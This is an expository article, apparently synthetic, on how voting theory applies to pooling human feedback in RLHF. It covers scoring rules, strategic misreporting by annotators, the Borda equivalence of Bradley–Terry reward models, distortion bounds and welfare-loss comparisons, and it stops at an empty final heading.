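# Strategic raters and the choice of scoring rule for pooling human feedback

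## Scoring rules, misreporting and pooled human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Raters compare or rank several answers to the same prompt, the developer combines their judgments into one signal, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well on it. Most model providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they run it, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026).

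Raters disagree, so pooling their feedback requires a rule. Voting theorists have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, and one of their best-known results is that almost every rule sometimes gives someone a reason to misreport their opinion. This misreporting is usually called strategic voting or manipulation. Researchers have given far less attention to how much it harms the group and whether the harm is ever large enough to make a different rule the better choice.

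### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and it picks up the harmful patterns in that writing along with the rest. RLHF comes afterwards. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps:

1. Annotators compare or rank several outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harm.
2. Where more than one annotator judged the same outputs, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.
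3. The developer fits a reward model to the results. This is a function that gives a score to any output, including outputs that nobody has judged.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

In step 1, annotators mostly compare two answers at a time and mark which is better, often on a scale with several degrees of preference. Training may not use those degrees. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes early work at Anthropic that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced each one to "A" or "B" for training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that when annotators rank a longer list, developers often break the ranking into pairs.

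The standard tool for step 3 is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a rater prefers output $y$ to output $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $r$ is the reward score and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Raters therefore split evenly between outputs with equal scores, and about 73% prefer an output that scores one point higher. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

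Step 2 affects which voting rule is used to pool the feedback, though developers tend to treat it as routine. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A. The developer can record either "A wins" or "60%". If the developer keeps only the majority verdict on each pair, the result is the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win. If the developer keeps the split, then under idealised conditions the reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, which awards points by position in each rater's ranking. Coyne finds that technical reports often justify choices of this kind only in part, or not at all. Skipping step 2 doesn't avoid the choice, because fitting one reward function to conflicting labels already pools them.

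Some developers publish their pooling rule. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA with more than 6,400 annotators, the team collected three to five labels per item and kept the three that agreed most. For its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the team averaged the three most similar labels and rounded to a whole number. With five annotators, both rules drop a label far from the others, whether it came from a misreport, a slip or an honest minority view. Filters like this can change the result substantially. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

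### Scoring rules and their shapes

A scoring rule for $m$ options is a list of points $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_m$, with $s_1 > s_m$. An option earns $s_1$ points from every rater who ranks it first, $s_2$ from every rater who ranks it second, and so on down. The option with the highest total wins. (The "proper scoring rules" that grade probability forecasts are something else.) The families that matter most are these:

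- **Borda:** $m-1, m-2, \dots, 1, 0$.
- **Plurality:** $1, 0, \dots, 0$.
- **k-approval:** one point for each of the first $k$ places, nothing below.
- **Truncated Borda, or k-Borda:** $k$ points for first place, $k-1$ for second, down to 1 for the $k$th place, nothing below.
- **Geometric rules with parameter p:** position $i$ earns $p^{m-i}$ if $p > 1$, and $1 - p^{m-i}$ if $0 < p < 1$.

Multiplying all the points by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes who wins. The scores 4, 3, 2, 1 and 8, 6, 4, 2 are the same rule. Only the relative size of the gaps between neighbouring places counts, so the gaps are the thing to look at. For five options:

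| Rule | Points | Gaps from top to bottom | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | convex |
| Geometric, p = 2 | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | convex |
| 3-Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | convex |
| Borda | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | on the border |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | neither |
| Geometric, p = 1/2 (times 16) | 15, 14, 12, 8, 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | concave |
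| 4-approval | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | concave |

*Nonconvergent Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Rules* (2013) calls a rule convex if the gaps in points between successive places never grow on the way down the ranking. This means $d_i \ge d_{i+1}$ for every $i$, where $d_i$ is the gap between place $i$ and the place below it. A rule is concave if the inequalities are reversed. Candidates compete mainly to collect first places under a convex rule and to avoid last places under a concave one.

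The geometric rules are useful because a single parameter, $p$, controls this difference. Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019) derive them in *How should we score athletes and candidates* from the modest requirement that deleting an option should not reorder the rest if every rater puts it first or every rater puts it last. Only the geometric rules, which include Borda as the case $p = 1$, meet this requirement in full. As $p$ grows, they approach plurality with ties broken by second places, then thirds. As $p$ shrinks towards zero, they approach a rule that picks the option with the fewest last places.

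Scoring rules can be more or less convex. The 1999 Motorcycle Grand Prix used a convex rule, with points of 25, 20, 16, 13 and so on, yet Emilio Alzamora took the 125cc title without winning a race, one point ahead of a rider who had won five. A steeper rule would have given that rider the title. However, plurality, the steepest rule, can elect an option that more than half the voters rank last, as Borda pointed out in 1781. Borda's own rule cannot do this, and neither can the concave geometric rules.

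The questions put to raters also limit which scoring rules a developer can switch to. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) identifies the scoring rules that can be computed when each rater ranks only a few of the options. With four options and questions about pairs, only Borda and reverse Borda can be computed. Questions about three options at a time allow more rules, but still not plurality. A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons is therefore limited to Borda among scoring rules, and would have to ask annotators a different question to try plurality or approval.

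### Two ways to misreport

A sincere report states the rater's true preferences. A misreport departs from them, and it succeeds if it gets the rater an outcome they like better. If $P_i$ is rater $i$'s true ranking, $P_{-i}$ the rankings of everyone else and $f$ the rule, then $P'_i$ is a successful misreport when rater $i$ truly prefers $f(P'_i, P_{-i})$ to $f(P_i, P_{-i})$. This definition assumes that the rater has a true ranking. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this for many annotation tasks, where people may make up a preference on the spot. Such an answer is noise, which is a different problem from deliberate misreporting. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on pooling preferences, lists strategic annotation as one reason why recorded choices may not match what annotators want.

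One basic way to misreport is to rank an option above its true place. Suppose five raters vote under plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. Two raters put A first, two put B first, and the fifth ranks C, then B, then A. If everyone reports sincerely, A and B tie, and A wins. If the fifth rater puts B first instead, B wins three to two. Supporters of a small party do the same thing when they vote for the large party closest to their views. The result is hard to object to here, since three of the five raters prefer B to A.

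The other move is to bury a rival. Suppose five raters score five options under Borda. Three rank them A, B, C, D, E, and two rank them B, A, C, D, E. A wins with 18 points to B's 17. If one of the two B supporters instead reports B, C, D, E, A, putting their true second choice last, A drops to 15 points and B wins, even though a majority prefers A.

Run the same lie through the other vectors and the shape of the rule starts to matter:

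| Rule | A and B, sincere | A and B, after the burial | Winner after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | A |
| Geometric, p = 2 | 64 and 56 | 57 and 56 | A |
| Borda | 18 and 17 | 15 and 17 | B |
| Geometric, p = 1/2 (times 16) | 73 and 72 | 59 and 72 | B |

Lifting a true second choice to the top gains it $s_1 - s_2$ points, and dropping it to the bottom (burial) loses it $s_2 - s_m$. These two amounts always add up to the full range of the rule, $s_1 - s_m$. With five options, burial removes three quarters of the range under Borda, just under half at $p = 2$, and fourteen fifteenths at $p = 1/2$. No scoring vector makes both changes small relative to the range, so a designer can only choose which one to make small.

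### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, apart from trivial cases, no rule can prevent both moves. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) states the theorem for any rule that takes a full ranking from each rater and returns one winner. If at least three different options can win, and the result does not depend on a single rater alone (a "dictator"), then some rater can gain by misreporting for at least one set of rankings. A rule is called strategyproof if no rater can ever gain this way.

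Both conditions are needed. A dictator has no reason to lie, and an ordinary majority vote between two possible winners is strategyproof, because a vote for the worse option can only help that option. Having two answers per question does not by itself make pairwise annotation strategyproof, because the reward model combines the pairs into one ranking over many outputs, so an answer about one pair can affect how a third output fares. However, the theorem does not transfer exactly to RLHF, since a trained language model gives a probability to every output instead of electing one.

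Another way to get a strategyproof rule is to restrict what raters can prefer. Such rules exist if the options lie along a line and every rater likes an option less the further it is from that rater's favourite point. Free-text answers to an open question probably don't meet these conditions.

What the theorem establishes is that a weak spot exists somewhere. It gives no hint of how often raters will find themselves at one. Mossel and Rácz put a floor under that frequency for the case where every ranking is equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture. For $n$ raters and $k$ options, the share of ranking profiles that somebody can exploit is at least

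$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67}\, k^{166}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the rule is from the nearest strategyproof one. This matters to theorists because the floor shrinks only polynomially as $n$ and $k$ grow, so manipulable profiles never become exponentially rare. As a number for an actual panel it is useless. With ten raters and five options it guarantees a chance of no more than one in $10^{222}$, and Mossel and Rácz themselves say that they made no attempt to tighten it.

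Even a good estimate of how often manipulation occurs would not measure the harm it does. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, point out that frequency and harm can diverge systematically, because the option a manipulator can most easily get elected is usually one that many sincere voters already like. A rule might therefore be easy to manipulate yet produce outcomes that are only slightly worse as a result. Checking this requires measuring how much manipulation worsens the outcome.

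### Measuring what the group gets

That number is welfare, and it always comes from the raters' true preferences, whatever they reported. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, use three measures that need only rankings. Write $b_i(c)$ for the number of options that rater $i$ truly ranks below the winner $c$. With $n$ raters and $m$ options, each measure runs from 0 to 100:

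- **Borda welfare**, the average standing of the winner: $100 \cdot \frac{\sum_i b_i(c)}{n(m-1)}$.
- **Rawls welfare**, its standing with the least satisfied rater: $100 \cdot \frac{\min_i b_i(c)}{m-1}$.
- **Nash welfare**, a compromise between the two that multiplies where Borda welfare adds: $100 \cdot \frac{\left(\prod_i b_i(c)\right)^{1/n}}{m-1}$.

In the burial example, the lie switches the outcome from A to B, which lowers Borda welfare from 90 to 85 and Nash welfare from about 89 to 84. Rawls welfare stays at 75 because nobody truly ranks either option below second place. A single last-place ranking would reduce Nash welfare to zero because the measure is a product.

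**Utilitarian welfare** is the average of what an outcome is worth to each rater, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(c)$, where $u_i(c)$ is rater $i$'s utility for outcome $c$. Unlike a ranking, it reflects how strongly people feel, but it does not depend on how evenly the benefit is spread. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both have a utilitarian welfare of 2, but the product of utilities is higher for the first.

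If raters are sincere, each welfare measure has a scoring rule that suits it. The Borda rule maximises Borda welfare by definition, and the geometric rule with $p = 1/2$ comes close to maximising Rawls welfare. For Nash welfare, Ianovski and colleagues propose a "Nash rule" that gives $\log(m-i)$ points for place $i$ and penalises last place so heavily that no number of first places can make up for it. For utilitarian welfare, Kondratev and colleagues restate a theorem that the best rule is the scoring rule in which $s_j$ equals the expected utility of a rater's $j$th choice, provided that each rater's utilities come independently from the same distribution and that distribution treats all options alike. Choosing a scoring vector then means guessing how fast value falls from one place in a ranking to the next.

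All of these matches assume honest rankings. When a rater misreports, how much welfare a rule loses is a separate question from whether the loss changes which rule is best. A rule that yields 90 under honest reports and loses 5 to misreporting is still best if its nearest competitor yields 80 and loses nothing. If the competitor instead yields 89.5 and loses nothing, a loss of one point is enough to change the choice.

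## How a reward model trained on pooled comparisons acts as a Borda count

Scoring rules matter for AI feedback because standard reward-model training already applies one, even if the developer didn't mean to choose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to many people's comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda counts. Two centuries of work on Borda voting, including how voters manipulate it, therefore applies to RLHF when the theorem's conditions hold.

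### The theorem and its proof

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input. The main example is the annotator's identity. A reward model takes a prompt and an output, with no record of who judged the output, so it must give each output a single score even where annotators disagree.

Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of annotators who prefer output $a$ to output $b$. When tastes differ, there may be no set of scores that reproduces all these shares under the Bradley–Terry model (also called Bradley–Terry–Luce). The developer fits the model anyway, choosing the scores $r$ that minimise

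$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \ne b} p(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2 .$$

The first part is large when the model gives a low probability to answers that are common in the data. The second part is an optional penalty on extreme scores, and any $\lambda > 0$ guarantees exactly one best solution.

The Borda count of an output is its average probability of being preferred,

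$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

where $m$ is the number of outputs and a comparison of an output with itself counts as half a win. This is the familiar Borda rule on a different scale, because an output's points from a ranking equal the number of comparisons it would win.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and complete freedom to give each output any score. Under those conditions $r(a) > r(b)$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$. The proof takes four steps, in a version close to the short one that Halpern and colleagues give:

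1. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For output $a$ this means $\lambda r(a) + \sum_{c \ne a}\sigma(r(a)-r(c)) = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a,c)$.
2. Leave out the penalty for a moment. The left side is then the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ against all the other outputs, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. Fitting matches these totals and need not match any single pair.
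3. Add one half to both sides for the comparison of $a$ with itself. The left side becomes $F(r(a))$, where $F(t) = \lambda t + \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$ is the same function for every output. The right side becomes $m \cdot BC(a)$.
4. $F$ always rises as $t$ rises. A higher Borda count therefore requires a higher score, and the other way round.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity in the second step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players. Several people later rediscovered it.

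Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Five people compare three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five like blue best. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their comparisons, without a penalty, gives this:

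| Pair | Share in the data | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts the wrong share for every pair and the wrong winner between red and blue. Each option's total is still right. For example, red's two shares add up to 140% in both columns.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues then tested the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They generated 2,048 comparisons from this population, trained a reward model on them and used it to fine-tune Gemma. The tuned model answered "red" almost every time. When they removed green from the options and repeated the procedure, the tuned model almost always answered "blue".

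### Wins are not utility

A Borda count records how often an output wins, but not by how much. Suppose 80% of annotators value output A at 1 and output B at 0, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 10. A wins 80% of the comparisons, so the pooled model scores it higher, by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ points if there is no penalty. But B has the higher average utility, 2.0 compared with 0.8 for A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe such a case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This omission benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the grant.

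Other scoring rules have the same problem. With only two outputs, they all pick the majority's favourite, and no other method can reliably do better from the same data. Suppose half the annotators prefer B to A and half prefer A to B. If the first half gain 3 from getting B and the others lose 1, B is better on average. If the first half gain 1 and the others lose 3, A is better. The recorded comparisons split evenly in both cases, so any algorithm must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one.

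With three outputs, Borda can rank the wrong one first even when the majority is right on every pair. In another example from the same work, C is worth 2 to everyone, B is worth 3 to 90% of annotators and 1 to the rest, and A is worth 10 to 60% and 0 to the rest. Average utilities are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers the output with the higher average in every pair. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the reward model puts B first. This happens because Borda adds up B's results against both other outputs, and its 90% to 10% win over C more than makes up for its 40% to 60% loss to A.

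The Borda order and the average-utility order agree if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every output. The orders can disagree when some outputs are more divisive than others, which seems likely for political or moral questions and less likely for whether a piece of code runs.

The problem can arise even when people don't disagree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a model's possible strategies as the candidates and users' queries as the voters. In their example, one strategy comes second on all three queries and has the highest total utility, but Borda picks another that comes first on two queries and last on the third. They also prove that, even with unlimited and noiseless comparisons, every training method can fall short of the best achievable utility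 by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

Evidence from real preference data is less direct. Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer indicated which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get harmful replies from a chatbot. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on the mixture. The hidden factor in this test was the criterion rather than the annotator. The researchers compared learned scores with Borda counts only on synthetic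 data, where the scores followed the counts closely.

### The incentive to misreport

The theorem shows that training on pooled comparisons ranks outputs by Borda count. Voters under Borda can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, so annotators can too. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the voting literature for the claim about voters but do not develop it further.

In the burial example, five raters score five options and A beats B by 18 points to 17. In an annotation task, one supporter of B can tell the same lie by answering that C, D and E are each better than A. A's share of comparisons won then falls from 90% to 75%, below B's 85%. A developer who audited only the comparisons between A and B would find nothing wrong, because the rater answered those truthfully.

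In the example with the 80% majority, nobody can gain by lying, because there are only two outputs. If we add four outputs that everyone ranks below both A and B, A averages 4.8 Borda points and B averages 4.2. If the whole minority then moves A to last place and nobody else changes their ranking, A drops to 4.0 and B wins. The lie helps the group in this case, raising average utility from 0.8 to 2.0.

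The argument proves that, if training follows Borda, an annotator or a bloc of annotators does better with a false report for some sets of preferences. It does not establish how often such preferences occur, how much welfare the group loses, or, as the example shows, whether the group loses any at all. It is also not evidence that any annotator has tried this.

The theorem also doesn't quite fit the case of a lone manipulator, because with unlimited comparisons from a large population, one person's share of the data is negligible. Siththaranjan and colleagues extend the result to a finite set of people, where one annotator can matter. Even then, annotators can only lie about the pairs they see.

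The developer cannot switch to another scoring rule, because Borda is the only one that can be computed from pairwise comparisons. If one of two annotators ranks the outputs b, a, c and the other ranks them c, a, b, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if the rankings are a, b, c and c, b, a. But output a has no first places in the first case and one in the second, so the developer cannot tell from the pairwise shares which outputs win under plurality.

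### Where the equivalence breaks

Reviewers in 2026 mostly accept the equivalence. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites it as an established result. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list RLHF among the systems that contain an implicit voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is more careful, stating that standard training "can encode Borda-like rules". This wording is better because real training departs from the theorem's conditions in ways that can change the winner.

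Whether the reward model matches a Borda count depends partly on which pairs the annotators see. In a more general theorem, Halpern and colleagues show that if a developer draws both outputs of each pair independently from some distribution, the reward model ranks outputs by their chance of beating a random draw from that distribution. In the colour example, red ranks above blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Below that share, blue ranks above red, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

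This matters for language models because the candidates usually come from a model that phrases the same answer in many ways, and each near-copy makes that answer count for more as an opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give less weight to outputs that resemble many others, though someone still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

If some outputs are compared against systematically different opponents from others, the proof fails at its third step, because each output then has its own $F$. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend the equivalence to this case. They cite Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. It is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same statistical model to users' votes.

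The theorem also lets every output have its own free score, whereas a real reward model computes all scores from shared parameters. Luise Ge and colleagues studied the simplest version in 2024, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a summary by one of the co-authors, reports that Bradley–Terry training then fails two basic requirements:

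- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers a to b, then a should rank above b.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some available reward function yields a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the result should be that ranking.

Plain Borda always satisfies the first property, Pareto optimality, but already fails the second, as the colours example shows. The loss of Pareto optimality is therefore a new defect, caused by the restriction on the reward.

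*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a case that has only one rater. In a numerical version of that case, the rater values an output at 0.1 times its first feature, plus its second feature. Output a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01). Their values are 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so the rater ranks them a, c, b. If the overall size of the reward's two weights is fixed, the two pairs that involve a dominate the loss because they differ widely in the first feature, and fitting puts nearly all the weight on that feature. The scores are then about 1 for a, 0 for b and −0.01 for c, which places b above c even though the only rater prefers c. With several raters, disagreement keeps the weights small in much the same way, without an imposed limit.

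Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded parameters. Linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if, among other assumptions, the feature differences between compared responses are equal in length and spread evenly across all directions, though majority consistency can fail even then. These failures all occur in constructed examples, and a large pool of annotators is rarely unanimous. Ge and colleagues designed a variant of Copeland that satisfies both Pareto optimality and majority consistency, but it is a combinatorial procedure rather than a loss that a developer can train on.

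The last departure comes after the reward model is trained, when developers penalise the language model for drifting from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. In the ideal case, the tuned model gives output $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $r(y)$ is the reward model's score, and $k$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. The Borda ranking then determines which outputs gain most relative to the reference model, but these may not be the most common outputs.

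In the 80% example, A scores $\ln 4$ higher than B. If the reference model gives B nine times as often as A, the tuned model still gives B 69% of the time at $k = 1$, but gives A 64% of the time at $k = 2$. If the reference model gave both equally often, the tuned model at $k = 1$ would give A 80% of the time, as if it drew an annotator at random for each answer. The result therefore depends on the size of the score gaps, while the theorem covers only the order of the scores.

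### Distortion under sincere reports

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility pooling can lose when everyone answers sincerely. They use distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1. Answers are somewhat noisy: a person with utilities $u$ chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. A higher $\beta$ means more consistent answers.

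If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many outputs. The proof imagines a small minority who value one special output at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority value the special output at 0 and all the others at some tiny amount. Strong preferences move the answer probabilities less per unit of utility than weak ones do, because $\sigma$ flattens out. The group sizes can therefore balance so that every pair splits evenly while the special output has a much higher average utility. Nothing in the data reveals which output it is.

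Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains on the same comparisons without a reward score. For large $\beta$ the worst cases look like this:

| Setting | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift from the reference model | between about β and the order of β² | about β/2 |
| Limited drift | can grow exponentially in β | about β/2 |
| Limited drift, outputs in a pair not drawn independently | no bound | about β/2 |

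Suppose that 1% of the time, people choose the worst possible output over the best. Then $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $D(\beta)$ is about 2.34, so Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility. Without a drift limit, the guarantee for Borda is a factor of $D(\beta)^2$, about 5.5, or at least 18% of the best average utility. Borda's true worst-case factor is above 2.34 and at most 5.5.

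The exponential result depends on one output, c, appearing in nearly all the comparisons even though the reference model almost never produces it. The reward model then fits the comparisons with c well and gets the rare comparison between a and b wrong. The drift limit keeps the tuned model from choosing c, so it has to choose between a and b using those bad scores. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF performs when the comparisons come from the reference model itself. RLHF's record is still disputed. A 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, which *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites, has the subtitle *RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner*.

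How the scoring rules compare also depends on the noise in people's answers. In the older theory, where everyone reports a fixed ranking without error, Borda has infinite distortion, and plurality has the lowest order of distortion possible for a rule that doesn't randomise. Gölz and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the theory, since few voting theorists would recommend plurality. When answers are noisy, people with weak preferences answer less consistently, so the answers carry some information about strength of preference, enough to give Borda a finite bound.

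Nash learning sets up a game between two models. Each produces an answer and is scored by the share of people who prefer it to the other answer. The goal of training is a model that no rival beats on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the solution is a known voting rule, the maximal lottery, which gives each answer a probability rather than picking a single winner. If one answer beats every other by majority, it gets probability 1. If majorities form a cycle, with red beating blue, blue beating green and green beating red, the lottery spreads the probability over all three.

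Their experiments on Gemma matched this. In the five-person example, a model trained with a method from this family almost always answered "blue", whether or not green was on the list. When majorities were circular, it named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour. A developer could switch to Nash learning without asking annotators anything new. However, Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for Nash learning assumes that annotators answer sincerely, as do their bounds for RLHF.

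## How welfare loss is measured, and when it changes the best rule

When a rater misreports, each rule has two welfare figures, one for sincere reports and one for the misreport, and the choice between rules depends on both.

### The condition for a change

Let $W(f)$ be the expected welfare of rule $f$ when every rater reports sincerely, and $W^*(f)$ its expected welfare when one or more raters misreport. Both figures use the raters' true preferences, and the expectation is over panels drawn from a preference culture. The welfare loss of $f$ is

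$$L(f) = W(f) - W^*(f).$$

Ianovski and colleagues compare these two figures in their simulation of fifteen scoring rules. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity with the sign reversed, in a benchmark that tests whether language models acting as voters can find profitable misreports.

Suppose $f$ is the best rule under sincere reports. Another rule $g$ overtakes it when $W^*(g) > W^*(f)$, which is the same as $W(g) - L(g) > W(f) - L(f)$. Rearranging gives

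$$L(f) - L(g) > W(f) - W(g).$$

The left side is the extra harm that misreporting does to $f$, and the right side is the lead $f$ has when everyone is sincere. With more than two rules, the best one under misreporting has the highest $W - L$.

A small loss can therefore change which rule is best if the rules were nearly tied, but if every rule loses the same amount, their order stays the same however large the loss. For example, rules that yield 80 and 70 keep their order if each loses 15 points. Misreporting sometimes helps the group, which makes the loss negative, and $g$ may then overtake a rule that loses nothing.

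Many voting rules seem to perform about equally well when voters are sincere. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) simulated three-candidate elections under 54 rules, with preferences drawn from six sources, including two surveys. It measured how often sincere voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility. Most rules had very similar scores, but a few, including plurality, were clearly worse. Modest differences in welfare loss could therefore easily reorder the leading rules, while plurality could reach the top only if the other rules' losses were large.

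The loss also equals the probability that misreporting changes the outcome, multiplied by the average drop in welfare when it does. Green-Armytage and colleagues measure something close to the first factor, reporting how often no group of voters could gain by misreporting. They present this alongside the efficiency score and argue that both are needed, because the assumption of sincere voting is least plausible for rules that voters can easily manipulate. But these two numbers aren't enough to calculate $L$, because neither measures the average drop in welfare.

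Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues chose the 600 elections in their benchmark for language models so that, under every rule, the model can profitably misreport in exactly half. This is sensible for testing a model's skill, but it removes any difference between the rules in how often such chances arise, so an average welfare change over these elections would not estimate $L$.

### A panel of five

One small panel shows the condition at work. Five raters rank six options, and alphabetical order breaks ties:

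- Rater 1: C A B D E F
- Raters 2 and 3: B A C D E F
- Rater 4: D A B C E F
- Rater 5: E C A B D F

Rater 1 wants C to win and considers reporting C D E F B A instead. The totals are:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, all sincere | 19 | 18 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 0 | A |
| Borda, rater 1 misreports | 15 | 16 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 2 | C |
| Plurality, either way | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
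| 3-approval, all sincere | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 3-approval, rater 1 misreports | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | A, on the tie-break |

The misreport leaves C's Borda total unchanged, because rater 1 already ranked C first. It works by taking four points from A and two from B. Burying A alone would backfire. If rater 1 reported C B D E F A, B would win with 19 points, and rater 1 prefers A to B.

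Suppose we measure an option's welfare by its sincere Borda total out of 25. Under sincere reports, Borda yields 76% and plurality 72%. After the misreport, Borda yields 68%. Plurality stays at 72% because Rater 1 has no profitable misreport under that rule, since neither A nor C can catch B with one more vote. Borda's 8-point loss is larger than its original 4-point lead, so plurality becomes the better rule.

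Plurality is no longer the best choice once 3-approval is included. 3-approval also picks A under sincere reports, and A still wins a 4–4 tie with C after the misreport, so the rule's figure stays at 76%. Rater 1 can't do better than that tie, because the other raters give A four approvals and C can get at most four in total.

This result depends entirely on the tie-break. If reverse alphabetical order broke ties, C would win under 3-approval too, welfare would drop to 68%, and plurality would be the best of the three. If a coin toss broke ties, the expected welfare of 3-approval would be 72%, the same as plurality. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues treat the tie-breaking order as part of each election because it determines which reports benefit a rater. No single tie-break limits the damage under every rule. *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections* (Bailey and Tovey, 2024)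 compared a fixed order with a random draw under plurality and under majority judgment, which elects the option with the highest median grade, and found that the two rules did better with different tie-breaks.

The welfare loss also depends on which rater misreports. Under Borda, rater 5 can also elect C, by reporting C E D F B A. Rater 2 or rater 3 can elect B by reporting B D C E F A, which lowers welfare only to 72%. Rater 4 cannot gain by misreporting. If the misreporting rater is chosen at random, Borda's expected welfare is 71.2%. Under plurality with ties broken alphabetically, no rater can gain by misreporting, so plurality still leads Borda, but by less than one percentage point instead of four.

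### The choice of yardstick

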